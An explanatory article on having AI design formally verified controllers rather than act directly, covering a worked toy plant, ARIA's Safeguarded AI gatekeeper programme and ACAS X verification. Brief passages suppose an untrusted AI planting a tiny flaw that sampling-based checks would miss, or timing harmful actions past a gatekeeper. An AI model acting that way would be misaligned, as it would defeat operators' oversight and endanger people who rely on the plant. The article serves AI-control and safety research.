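# AI-synthesized verified controllers: having an AI build a checked controller instead of controlling directly

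## What changes when an AI builds the controller instead of being the controller?

A controller is a rule that keeps a physical process where its operators want it, as a thermostat does for a room or an autopilot for an aircraft. Engineers have so far designed most controllers themselves. An AI system can be used in two ways. In direct control, it reads the instruments and chooses each action for as long as the process runs. Alternatively, it can design a controller beforehand and submit it, with a proof of its safety, to a separate checking program. If the controller passes, it goes into service and the AI has no further part in running the process. A controller produced this way is an AI-synthesized verified controller. Its advantage is that operators can rely on the check without having to decide whether to trust the AI.

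### The loop and the proof

Control engineers call the thing being controlled, such as an aeroplane, the plant. A sensor measures the plant, the controller turns the measurement into an action, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a hinged surface on a wing) carries the action out. The plant responds, the sensor measures again, and the cycle, called the control loop, repeats. Machine-learning researchers call the controller a policy, and the two words mean the same thing here.

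To prove something about a loop, someone has to supply a world model and a safety specification as well as the controller. The world model describes mathematically how the plant and its surroundings respond to actions, and the safety specification states mathematically which behaviour is acceptable. The proof takes the form of a certificate, which ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and a funder of work in this area, describes as an efficiently checkable argument that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. A program called the verifier checks the certificate and either accepts it or, in many designs, returns a counterexample, which is a specific state or run of the plant in which the claim fails.

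An accepted certificate supports its claim only for certain starting states, disturbances and possible plant behaviors, which together make up the verified envelope. The proof doesn't show whether the claim holds outside that envelope.

### A plant small enough to check by hand

Suppose the state of a plant is a single number x, and the operators want it at zero. Each second x becomes 1.2x + u, where u is the action. With no action, x grows by 20% a second, so the plant is unstable. The actuator can only apply values of u between -1 and 1. The controller sets u = -0.7x, cut off at those limits, so at x = 3 the formula gives -2.1 but the actuator applies -1. The specification requires x to converge to zero.

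For positive x up to 10/7 (about 1.43), the actuator can deliver the full -0.7x, so the next state is 1.2x - 0.7x = 0.5x and the deviation halves every second. The same holds for negative x with the signs reversed.

Above 1.43 the actuator is stuck at -1 and the next state is 1.2x - 1. Here it helps to follow the gap between x and 5:

5 - (1.2x - 1) = 6 - 1.2x = 1.2(5 - x)

The gap between x and 5 grows by 20% every second, so x keeps falling until it enters the region where x halves every second. Starting at 4, x falls to 3.8, then 3.56, then 3.27, and drops below 1.43 after seven seconds. Starting at 4.9, it takes twenty seconds. Every start between -5 and 5, excluding the endpoints, therefore returns to zero, and that interval is the envelope.

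At exactly 5, the best available push only holds the plant still, since 1.2 × 5 - 1 = 5. From 5.5, the same push takes it to 5.6, then 5.72, then 5.86. The excess over 5 grows by 20% a second, so the plant runs away. No controller could prevent this, not even a superhuman AI choosing each action live, because -1 is the actuator's hardest push and any other action leaves x higher.

The certificate for this controller is the absolute value of x. If it falls at every step, everywhere in the envelope, the plant settles. A quantity used this way is called a Lyapunov function. The verifier has to check two inequalities, both using only school algebra: 0.5x < x for positive x up to 1.43, and 1.2x - 1 < x for x between 1.43 and 5.

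The toy plant's ceiling at 5 is an instance of a general limit. Ma (1991), in *Unstabilizability of Linear Unstable Systems with Input Limits*, showed that no control method can return a strictly unstable linear plant with actuator limits to its target from every start. *Ball on a beam* (2010), which studies a ball rolling on a tilting beam, distinguishes two sets of starts. The first contains every start from which some sequence of allowed actions reaches the target. The second, a controller's basin of attraction, contains every start from which that controller reaches it. The basin always lies inside the first set, and a good controller's basin fills it. In the toy plant both sets are the interval from -5 to 5, so no controller can recover from more starts than -0.7x does. In a realistic plant, the verified envelope is often smaller than the basin, because the proof may not cover every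 state the controller can handle.

### What the AI can hand over

Direct control already exists in research systems. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control engineering, gives the example of RT-2, a model that takes in images and language and outputs a robot's actions, with essentially no formal guarantee. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) trained a model to produce control settings for a simulated nuclear reactor, six numbers at a time, and judged it by what the simulated reactor then did. The best model reported succeeded in 97.4% of runs. That is a respectable result for a learned system, but about one run in forty failed, and the result doesn't identify the states in which failure is impossible.

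The alternative is for the AI to deliver an artifact, and the artifact can take three forms.

An AI can build a controller that an engineer can read, such as the rule u = -0.7x. Much of industry uses a slightly more complex rule, the PID controller, whose action is a weighted sum of the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Designing one means choosing the three weights, called gains. *When control meets large language models* (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-R1 choose the gains offline for a given plant and plotted how the plant then reacted to a sudden change of target. An engineer can inspect the gains and the plot and object to either. The plot shows only one run, so a proof would be a further step. An AI can also write readable control code for factory machinery. Du and Chan cite LLM4PLC, in which a language model writes such code and classical tools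 verify it before deployment.

The artifact can also be a neural network that comes with a certificate. People can't read a network's thousands of weights the way they can read -0.7x, but verification doesn't require them to. For the toy plant, the verifier would need to confirm that 1.2x plus the network's output has a smaller absolute value than x for every nonzero x in the envelope. This check has the same form however the network computes its output. In *Safeguarded AI*, an ARIA programme thesis revised in May 2026, Ammann emphasizes certificates that are themselves trained networks, for plants where writing a certificate by hand is infeasible.

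The AI can instead deliver a runtime shield, a small verified component that sits between another controller and the actuator and blocks or replaces unsafe actions. A shield for the toy plant could allow any action that keeps the next state within 4.9 of zero, and otherwise apply the trusted rule -0.7x. At x = 4.5, an unverified controller might propose u = 0, which would move the plant to 5.4, beyond recovery. The shield substitutes -1, and the plant moves to 4.4. This guarantee is weaker than the full controller's, because the shield always keeps x within 4.9 of zero, but a bad enough controller behind it could leave x near 4.9 and never return it to zero. Of the three artifacts, only the shield lets an AI keep choosing actions while the plant runs.

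An AI can also adjust the settings of a conventional controller during operation, which falls between controlling directly and building the controller. *When control meets large language models* describes a version in which the language model repeatedly receives the current PID gains and some performance figures, then proposes new gains. Du and Chan call this supervisory use and think it is the best compromise for present deployments, provided that a certified inner loop keeps the plant stable and a filter checks each new setting. How much it differs from direct control depends on how often the settings change and who checks them.

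### The case for the artifact

A proof covers every state in the envelope, including those nobody would think to test. Suppose the AI delivers the toy controller with a single flaw: for x between 4.21 and 4.22 it pushes the wrong way, with u = 1. A tester runs the plant from 99 starting points, from -4.9 to 4.9 in steps of 0.1. All the runs settle at zero because none passes through the bad strip. A start at 4.215 jumps to 6.06 and never comes back. A sound verifier cannot accept this controller, because it has to establish the inequality for all x. In *Safeguarded AI*, the earlier version of the ARIA thesis, Dalrymple (2024) makes the same criticism of the tests that AI companies run on their models. Each test covers only a finite set of questions, and finding no fault gives little confidence about questions outside that set. He asks instead for a guarantee over an infinite family of starting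 conditions.

A delivered controller does not change after it is checked; if it did, the check would be of little use. The same measurement produces the same action next year as today. A language model in the loop, as ordinarily run, lacks this consistency. Du and Chan point out that identical prompts can yield different outputs, so they have to model the output as a random draw with an error that may be large on rare occasions. The rule -0.7x also takes only a number as input, so nobody can manipulate it with text.

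Speed matters most where the plant is unstable. In the toy plant, a single missed action at x = 4.5 is fatal, since the state goes to 5.4 by itself. Real plants can diverge much faster. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, describes the X-29, an experimental American jet with forward-swept wings, whose flight computers read the sensors and issued commands 80 times a second. In some flight conditions its instability had a rate of 6 per second, so an uncorrected deviation would double about every 0.12 seconds and grow some 400-fold in one second. Du and Chan put language models on a timescale of seconds to minutes, with RT-2 somewhat under a second, and rule them out for millisecond feedback. The speed argument applies to large models and could weaken as they get faster. A small trained network can already run quickly enough for most loops, and once someone has frozen and verified it, it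 is an artifact of the second kind.

Then there is the question of what people have to inspect. Finding a controller and its certificate can take enormous search, while checking them can be simple, so the search can go to an AI that nobody trusts and the check to a program that people can read. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, put a basic proof checker at a few hundred lines of code. Ammann draws the consequence that trust then concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and that these are what people must audit with care. (Verifiers for neural networks in a control loop are generally much larger programs than a bare proof checker, so the figure is a best case.)

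Finally, an AI that only delivers controllers never operates the actuators, so its errors, or any aims it might have, can affect the plant only through a controller that has passed the check. Under direct control, each action could be a mistake, and on a fast plant no person can review every action. For anyone worried about a capable AI that behaves well under observation and badly later, this is probably the most important reason to have the AI build the controller, although the AI still chooses which of the acceptable controllers to deliver.

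Du and Chan's survey broadly supports the argument. Across the methods they review, the guarantee weakens as the language model moves closer to the fast loop. It is strongest where the model works offline and classical tools verify the result, weaker where the model supervises, and at best empirical where the model acts. But the survey only classifies published systems, and nobody has run the same task under all these arrangements. The pattern is also partly true by construction, since offline work is where there is time for verification.

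### What the proof does not cover

A certificate proves that a controller meets a specification in a world model. If the model or the specification is wrong, the plant can fail even with a correct proof.

The toy plant's model has no disturbances or measurement errors, assumes that x grows by exactly 20% a second, and lets the actuator jump from -1 to 1 instantly, though a real actuator takes time to move. If x grows faster in the real plant than in the model, the true envelope is narrower than the proved one, but the certificate doesn't show this. Dalrymple argues that teams of people must audit the model because it is the root of trust for everything that follows.

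Stein's history of the X-29 shows that experts can miss such an omission. Several teams used automated synthesis tools early in the design, and realized only late that the aircraft was almost too unstable to control with the hardware it had. The flexing of the airframe and the sampling rate of the computers limited how quickly any controller could reliably act, and the tools had obscured the consequences. No team found a controller that met the usual military stability margins, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, a fighter with an instability about half as severe, crashed on landing in February 1989. Stein relays press reports that the control hardware worked, and that the aircraft crashed because the control laws became unstable once the wing and tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could. In both cases, a hardware limit decided the outcome.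 Neither is an example of a formally verified controller failing, but a proof about either aircraft would have been only as reliable as its account of that limit.

A wrong specification is harder to notice, because the controller does exactly what its designers asked for. The toy specification requires only that x return to zero. Every rule of the form u = -kx, cut off at the actuator's limits, meets it over the same envelope if k is strictly between 0.2 and 2.2. With k = 0.7, the deviation halves each second once it is small. With k = 2.19, a small deviation changes sign every second and shrinks by only 1% each time, so the actuator swings back and forth for minutes and may well wear out. The verifier accepts both, so an AI could deliver either. An operator who wants the first has to add a limit on the swings or on the settling time to the specification.

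## What have guaranteed-safe AI researchers and ARIA proposed?

In May 2024, Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed that all safety-critical AI systems should carry the sort of guarantee that the toy controller has. They call such systems guaranteed safe AI. A world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce the guarantee. The researchers also ask for two things that a control engineer might not. The specification should encode how much risk society accepts, preferably after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the AI that bears on safety, and where it can't be exact, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few.

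The AI's output does not have to be a controller. The paper's examples include a translated computer program, a DNA sequence for a laboratory to synthesize, and a self-driving car. Control is one of the easier cases because control engineers routinely write formal specifications, whereas nobody has a good formal definition of harmful advice from a chatbot.

### Grading the model and the check

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no model, and level 1 uses a trained simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 2, machine learning produces a range of causal models, and people test whether the range gives enough weight to models scientists have already proposed. At level 3, human experts audit the models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level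 5 needs no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world. Most controllers can't meet that standard, because in some possible worlds the actuator is too weak for the plant.

Even an audited model can be wrong, and the paper gives a simple way to account for this in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller proved safe for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. A controller that acts 80 times a second, like the X-29's, takes 288,000 steps in an hour. With ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for that hour is only about 75%. This bound is pessimistic because it counts every modelling error as an accident, but it suggests that strong guarantees are hard to give over long periods. As one remedy, the paper proposes deploying a system for a fixed term, after which it shuts down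 or enters a safe mode unless it has passed verification again.

The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, written as V0 to V10 in ARIA's documents. The levels up to V5 cover various kinds of testing. The next four are easiest to compare using the flawed toy controller, which pushes the wrong way when x is between 4.21 and 4.22. Suppose a verifier draws states at random between -5 and 5 and checks whether one step brings x closer to zero. Each draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing between 4.21 and 4.22.

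| Level | What the verifier provides | On the flawed toy controller |
|---|---|---|
| V6 | Sampling that would cover every case if it ran forever | It finds the strip eventually, but a run of clean draws doesn't reveal how much is left to cover |
| V7 | The same coverage, with a search that starts where trouble is likeliest and looks at the controller's internal workings | It can see that the rule changes at 4.21 and test there first |
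| V8 | A formula for how much it has covered after a finite time | After about 4,600 clean draws, it could state with 99% confidence that bad states fill at most 0.1% of the interval |
| V9 | An upper bound on the probability of failure that is certain to hold in the world model; a full proof is the case where the bound is zero | It can't prove that x moves towards zero everywhere, so it rejects the controller |

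V10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check, like the one for the toy plant. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need V8 or higher.

For controllers that come from an untrusted AI, the step from V8 to V9 probably matters more than the scale suggests. Random sampling limits how large a flaw can be, but not how often someone steers the plant into it. An AI could deliberately build in a flaw that crashes the plant and confine it to a billionth of the sampled range. A full proof would rule out even a flaw that small.

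The world may be too complicated to model this well, though this worry is much less serious for a pump than for a city. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, which modeling at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI would need an accurate world model to escape human control through elaborate plans, so anyone who fears such an AI should expect that people can have accurate models too. This argument seems weaker than the others, because a safety proof has to cover every disturbance and a planner needs only one course of action that works. A model that is good enough for planning may therefore be useless for the proof.

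Two of the seventeen, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already made a stricter proposal for provably safe systems in 2023. As Dalrymple and colleagues summarized it in 2024, conventional software that people can formally verify would replace neural networks in deployed systems, or at least in their key modules. An AI could write this software directly, or automated tools could work out what algorithm a trained network has learned and turn it into code. In control, for example, a network might learn the rule u = -0.7x, and only the rule would be deployed. Extracting a readable rule may be hard, though. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, so in some domains a readable model of the world will be easier to get than a readable policy.

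Tegmark and Omohundro also want the proofs to cover hardware, because attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips they ran on. Each sensor, actuator and processor would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and proofs about larger systems would build on these. For the toy plant, someone would have to prove that the actuator can deliver every push the model assumes. That sounds difficult, because the actuator is a valve and valves wear with use.

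### ARIA's gatekeeper

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to build a working version of these ideas. Its first director was Dalrymple, who led the drafting of the 2024 paper. Dalrymple's thesis for the programme appeared in February 2024 and was revised as version 1.1 after public feedback. The thesis's central idea is the gatekeeper, a safeguard with three parts, each of which starts from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems).

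The first part helps human experts write the world model and the specifications. The second searches for proofs about how a physical system will behave when a neural network controls it, and produces certificates for a formally verified proof checker. The third uses training to turn a frontier model into a network that is easy to verify, for example by pruning (deleting parts of the network) or distillation (training a new network to imitate the old one).

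The thesis describes the product of this training as a special-purpose policy that would perform well in ordinary conditions and carry a safety guarantee for one domain over a limited time. Besides checking the trained policy, the verifier can rule out unsafe actions during training before the policy tries them, and any counterexamples it finds can become new training data.

Dalrymple also asks for a backup policy, which takes over when verification of the main policy fails. The backup performs somewhat worse but has a stronger guarantee that covers more situations. A monitor compares incoming sensor data with the world model, especially the quantities on which the proof depends. In the toy plant, the model predicts that x = 2 with a push of -1 leads to 1.4. If the sensor reads 1.6, x is growing by 30% a second instead of 20%, and the true envelope ends at 3.33 instead of 5. Switching to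 a backup could still save the plant at x = 2, but no controller could save it at x = 4.

Version 1.1 relaxed the standard of proof from sound bounds to levels V7–V9, provided the weaker methods included adversarial training. The programme was therefore willing to fund work at V7, one level below what the 2024 paper counts as strong.

The thesis's goal was to demonstrate in simulation a learned controller that was safer and performed better than uncertified ones, and then to deploy one in production in a suitable area. Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials.

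### Certifying a policy and checking an action

ARIA's thesis uses the word "gatekeeper" for two arrangements that affect the control loop very differently. A gatekeeper can certify a whole policy before deployment, or check individual actions or plans while the system is in use. The passage on policy training describes certification in advance, but the passage on safety guarantees refers to verifying "a given action or plan", and the thesis also allows for a verifier fast enough to run in real time.

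Certifying the policy removes the frontier model from the control loop. The deployed network may be derived from a frontier model and could still be large, but it is frozen and special-purpose, and it is the same network that the verifier checked.

When the gatekeeper checks individual actions, the frontier model stays in the control loop. It proposes an action, the gatekeeper approves or blocks it, and the plant waits for the next proposal. But checking one action is much easier than verifying a whole controller. At x = 4.5, confirming that a push of -1 keeps the toy plant within 4.9 of zero takes one line of arithmetic, while certifying the controller requires proving an inequality for every x in the envelope. Dalrymple similarly argues for checking during operation because covering all possible cases in advance can require exponential computation.

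In this arrangement, the model must propose each command and the gatekeeper must check it before the plant needs it. On the X-29, the two steps together would have had to fit within 12.5 milliseconds. If a proposal is late or blocked, the plant has no command to follow, so a backup must always be ready.

An AI that proposes actions chooses again at every step, knowing the current state, so an untrustworthy one could wait for a moment when the gatekeeper permits something harmful that the specification overlooked. An AI that delivers a policy chooses only once, before it knows how events will unfold. The policy could in principle contain a similar trap, but people can take their time examining it before it controls the plant.

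Checking a plan lets the model return less often, but on an unstable plant this gains little if the plan is just a list of future actions. Suppose the model plans from x = 4.00 when the true state is 4.01. The predicted and real plants receive the same actions, so the error grows by 20% a second whichever actions the plan contains, and reaches about 0.95 after 25 seconds. The model must replan well before then, or the plan must include a rule for reacting to measurements, which makes it a policy. For a warehouse that reorders stock once a week, a checked plan may be enough.

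The 2024 paper allows both arrangements, which it calls static and runtime verification, so a guaranteed safe AI system could still have a frontier model choosing every action.

### The pivot away from control

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to train the verifiable policies. It had set aside £18 million for a single non-profit to do this work, and its plan allowed up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls telling colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would more likely than not select nobody. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would soon arrive by default.

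Relying on general AI progress is a reasonable bet for proof search, because AI companies have their own reasons to train models on formal mathematics and verified software. It is less clear that general progress will supply the rest of what is needed, because a company that sells general-purpose models has no particular reason to develop methods for shrinking them into certified grid controllers.

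Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote the current thesis, version 2.0, in May 2026. It moves the £18 million into tools that help large numbers of AI agents write mathematical models and proofs, and help people audit the results. None of its technical areas has the stated task of training special-purpose policies.

Ammann also gives up one of the programme's original political aims, which was to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. She now considers a timely consensus less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead. As a related reason, ARIA's programme page says events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection against people who can get the same model without one.

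ARIA now puts cybersecurity first. It dropped a planned funding call for applications in physical systems but let projects already under way finish. Version 2.0 keeps physical control as a later goal, using a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller whose combined behavior has a certificate. It is unclear from the wording whether the main controller could be a frontier model. If the monitor and backup could guarantee safety by themselves, the certificate for the combination might hold whatever the main controller did. Version 2.0 also includes planning tools that make recommendations with checkable guarantees and leave the decision to people.

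### What the programme has funded

ARIA has not publicly reported a finished controller from the programme. Individual teams may have built prototypes, but most of the work ARIA describes is on steps that come before building a controller, or on other topics.

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, whose task is to define the languages in which later teams can write models, specifications and certificates. Several would be useful for verified control, including one on certificates for systems with random behavior and another on faster verification of neural networks.

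ARIA funded nine research teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The ARIA programme page features one of these teams, which works on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses, and it is now working with companies on products. This work is the groundwork for a world model, but the page mentions no verified policy resulting from it.

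ARIA's newer funding goes to software. In May 2026, it issued a £20 million call for teams to build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify a component, one for an independent team to attack it, and one to choose the next target. ARIA has since announced eight projects worth £22 million, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In September 2026, ARIA opened its latest call, which is also for verified security software.

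AI-written proofs could greatly reduce the labour of verifying software. According to the call, verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, put verified components including seL4 into real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter, where they withstood sustained attacks by testers. Such components stop an intruder from taking over the computer that runs the controller, but showing that the controller itself will keep the helicopter in the air takes a separate proof that includes a model of the aircraft.

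## What does aircraft collision avoidance show about policies computed in advance?

Airliners carry a warning system for the last minute before a possible mid-air collision, when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. Since the early 2010s, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, has supported development of a new family of systems called ACAS X. An optimization program computes a table of numbers on the ground, and the system uses that table to look up its decisions in flight. The program is far simpler than a frontier model, but the division of labour resembles the one ARIA proposed, because software produces a policy, people check it, and the aircraft carries a frozen copy.

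ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives only vertical instructions, while ACAS Xu, for large unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. ACAS Xa succeeds TCAS, a system of hand-written rules that came into wide use in the mid-1990s. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and, if they come too close, compares a standard climb with a standard descent. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical space between the aircraft, then the mildest instruction that leaves enough. Many more rules handle the exceptions. Changing one of them can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways engineers find hard to predict, so even small revisions need extensive analysis.

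### Turning penalties into a table

ACAS X starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. The model lists the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and the penalty or reward for each outcome.

For ACAS Xa, a state consists of the altitude difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous instruction, and the time left until they lose horizontal separation. Using the time left to represent all the horizontal motion, which the system can't influence, keeps the table small enough to compute. The actions are to stay silent or issue one of 16 instructions, called advisories. The mildest only limit how fast the pilot may climb or descend, and the strongest require a climb or descent of at least 2,500 feet a minute.

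*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists noisy sensors and variable pilot behavior among the reasons collision avoidance systems are hard to build. Its Markov decision process treats both the pilot's response delay and the acceleration of the other aircraft, called the intruder, as random. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer model the delay as random because a policy optimized for pilots who always respond can become less safe when they don't.

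A collision carries a large penalty. Issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory carries a small one, because pilots learn to distrust a system that interrupts them needlessly. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a collision and 0.01 for an advisory. In a close encounter, the risk of collision is 0.4 if the system issues no advisory and 0.05 if it orders a climb. The expected penalty is then 0.4 without an advisory and 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 with one, so the system orders the climb. In a wide encounter, the risks are 0.005 and 0.001. The expected penalties are 0.005 and 0.011, so the system issues no advisory, even though a climb would slightly reduce the risk of collision.

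The optimizer finds such costs by dynamic programming, which works backwards in time. It begins at the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation, when each state either is a collision or isn't. One step earlier, it works out the cost of each action in each state from the costs it already has:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate penalty for taking action a in state s, P is the probability that state s′ comes next, and the minimum is the cost of the best action a′ available in s′. The optimizer then moves back another step and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole table.

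One second before the two encounters above, the system might be in a state where silence leads to the close encounter with probability 0.1 and to the wide one with probability 0.9. The best actions in those encounters cost 0.06 and 0.005, so silence now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0105. If ordering a climb now would leave a collision risk of 0.002, it would cost 0.012. Waiting has the lower expected cost because the system can still order the climb a second later if the encounter turns out to be close. The policy that Katz and colleagues illustrate also waits when both aircraft fly level at nearly the same altitude, until it is clearer whether the intruder will end up above or below. It also stays silent when a collision is so near that no maneuver can prevent it, as with the toy plant beyond 5.

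In flight, the tracking software doesn't know the exact state, so it supplies a set of possible states with a probability for each. ACAS X looks up the cost of each action in each possible state, interpolating between table entries where necessary, and averages the costs, weighted by probability. If the aircraft are in the close encounter with probability 0.1 and in the wide one with probability 0.9, the average cost is 0.0445 for silence and 0.0159 for the climb. The system orders the climb, although silence would cost less in the likelier state. With these costs, a 2% chance of the close encounter is enough to trigger the climb. The odds are the same as in the waiting example, where a delay would have settled the question before any harm was done, but here the close encounter may already have begun.

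The averaging is an approximation, because the optimizer fills in the table as if the exact state will always be known. Before choosing an action, ACAS X also adjusts its ratings to account for what the model leaves out. For example, it discourages descents near the ground, and it heavily penalizes climbing if another equipped aircraft has already announced that it will climb. With several intruders, it rates each action by its worst result against any one of them.

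A computed policy is optimal only for the model and penalties that people supply. ACAS X's developers spent 15 months alternating between simulating encounters and revising the logic, making some changes by hand and others through automated search.

### Simulation, flight tests and approval

To make the simulated encounters realistic, researchers took nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, picked out the moments when aircraft came close, and fitted a probability model to them. The model captures how variables are related. For example, aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster. Engineers draw new encounters from the model, simulate them, and count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

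If such an event happens once in a billion encounters, estimating its rate reliably takes billions of simulations. Engineers therefore simulate dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correct the estimate for the bias. They also use adaptive stress testing, in which a learning program searches for the most likely way for the system to fail. These methods don't cover every case, but they can include noisy sensors, slow pilots and turning aircraft, which are difficult to put into a proof.

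ACAS Xa then went through two series of test flights, with 279 scripted encounters. Katz and colleagues say the team used the results mainly to correct the simulator and find performance problems. There were far too few flights to measure rare failures, and the pilots had to keep the aircraft safely apart anyway. The system then flew in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months, which showed that its traffic warnings and tracking software needed adjusting.

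Committees of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and air traffic controllers discussed the results and agreed on a technical standard, which includes the decision logic as computer code. The FAA then issued instructions for manufacturers building the system. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists ACAS Xa, its companion version Xo, and the latest TCAS as the only collision avoidance systems currently mandated for operations in Europe. Once in service, the equipment broadcasts every advisory it issues, and regulators and researchers collect these broadcasts to look for faults.

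It is hard to say how much better ACAS X performs than TCAS. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both carry it and their pilots follow its instructions. They give no matching figures for ACAS X, but they say its developers dramatically reduced unwanted alerts by using records of where TCAS had issued them. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a promotional page from a computing center, claims fewer nuisance alerts and better safety after billions of simulated flight hours, also without figures. Both claims are plausible, since the developers optimized for these two aims.

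Accident records won't show soon whether ACAS X reduces mid-air collisions. Jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year and have a mid-air collision about once in 650 million hours, or roughly once every nine years. Even if ACAS X halved that rate, detecting the difference would take decades.

### What the proofs cover

No one can prove that ACAS X prevents every near mid-air collision, because some encounters begin too late for any advisory to help. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead asked where the advice in ACAS X's table is provably safe. They worked with the developers on run 13, a version of the table that predates the approved system.

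The table was too big to verify directly. By the team's later count, it defines 29,212,664 regions within which the system interpolates. The researchers therefore started with the advisories instead. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which no near mid-air collision can occur if the pilot obeys.

A pilot in level flight receives an order to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of g or more, and in the simplest version the pilot responds immediately. At the slowest permitted acceleration, the aircraft reaches the ordered speed after 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet, and has gained 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. In that time, an intruder flying level at the original altitude and closing at 800 feet a second covers about 4,450 feet. It must still be more than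 500 feet away at the end, so it has to start more than 4,950 feet away. A pilot who climbs harder gains more room, so this one calculation covers every permitted climb. In fuller versions of the model, the pilot may take several seconds to respond and may accelerate the wrong way before then, so the safe region is smaller.

The researchers proved their formulas correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Each formula reduces checking the safety of infinitely many future flight paths to arithmetic on the current state, so the researchers could check the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points.

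Assuming a three-second delay, the researchers found that 97.7% of the points were either safe or could not be made safe by any available advisory. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice failed the check but a different advisory would have passed. They called these points counterexamples.

The 97.7% includes the hopeless points, so it overstates the share proved safe. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports the two groups separately for the roughly 196 billion points at which no advisory was yet in force. With a three-second delay, there were 15.0 billion counterexamples and 11.6 billion hopeless points, at which no advisory passed. The table's advice was provably safe in the model at the remaining 86% or so. This check found almost as many counterexamples as the 2015 one but covered less than a third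 of the points, so the earlier 2.3% may understate how often the table could have done better.

However, the check was stricter than necessary. It required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, whereas ACAS X can change its advice every second. In many counterexamples, the table began with a mild advisory and would have strengthened it later. The 2016 paper therefore adds a weaker condition, under which an advisory passes if a later one can still keep the aircraft safe. This reduced the number of counterexamples from billions to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

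Some of the counterexamples exposed real faults. In one, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards an intruder that is 1,200 feet higher and descending equally fast. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet a second. If neither changed course, they would reach the same altitude after 12 seconds and meet horizontally 10 seconds later, with about 1,000 feet of vertical separation. But the table's advice is not to climb, so the pilot levels off, the intruder keeps descending, and they meet with 67 feet of vertical separation. The main cause was a poor estimate in the table of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving. They had also found a very similar case in simulation, so the proof was not the only way to catch this fault.

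In a case that fails even the weaker condition, both aircraft are descending slowly towards each other and the table's advice is to maintain the descent. The equipped aircraft is already descending at 2,000 feet a minute, and the strongest order available, to descend at 2,500 feet a minute, is not enough to get it clear, though an immediate climb would have been.

The developers turned many counterexamples into simulation tests. The researchers also discussed building the safe regions into ACAS X, for instance by replacing any advisory that fails the check. The safe regions would then act as a runtime shield.

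Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because it covers only the grid points, not the interpolated values between them. It also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft and an intruder that flies in a straight line, and it leaves out the last-minute cost adjustments.

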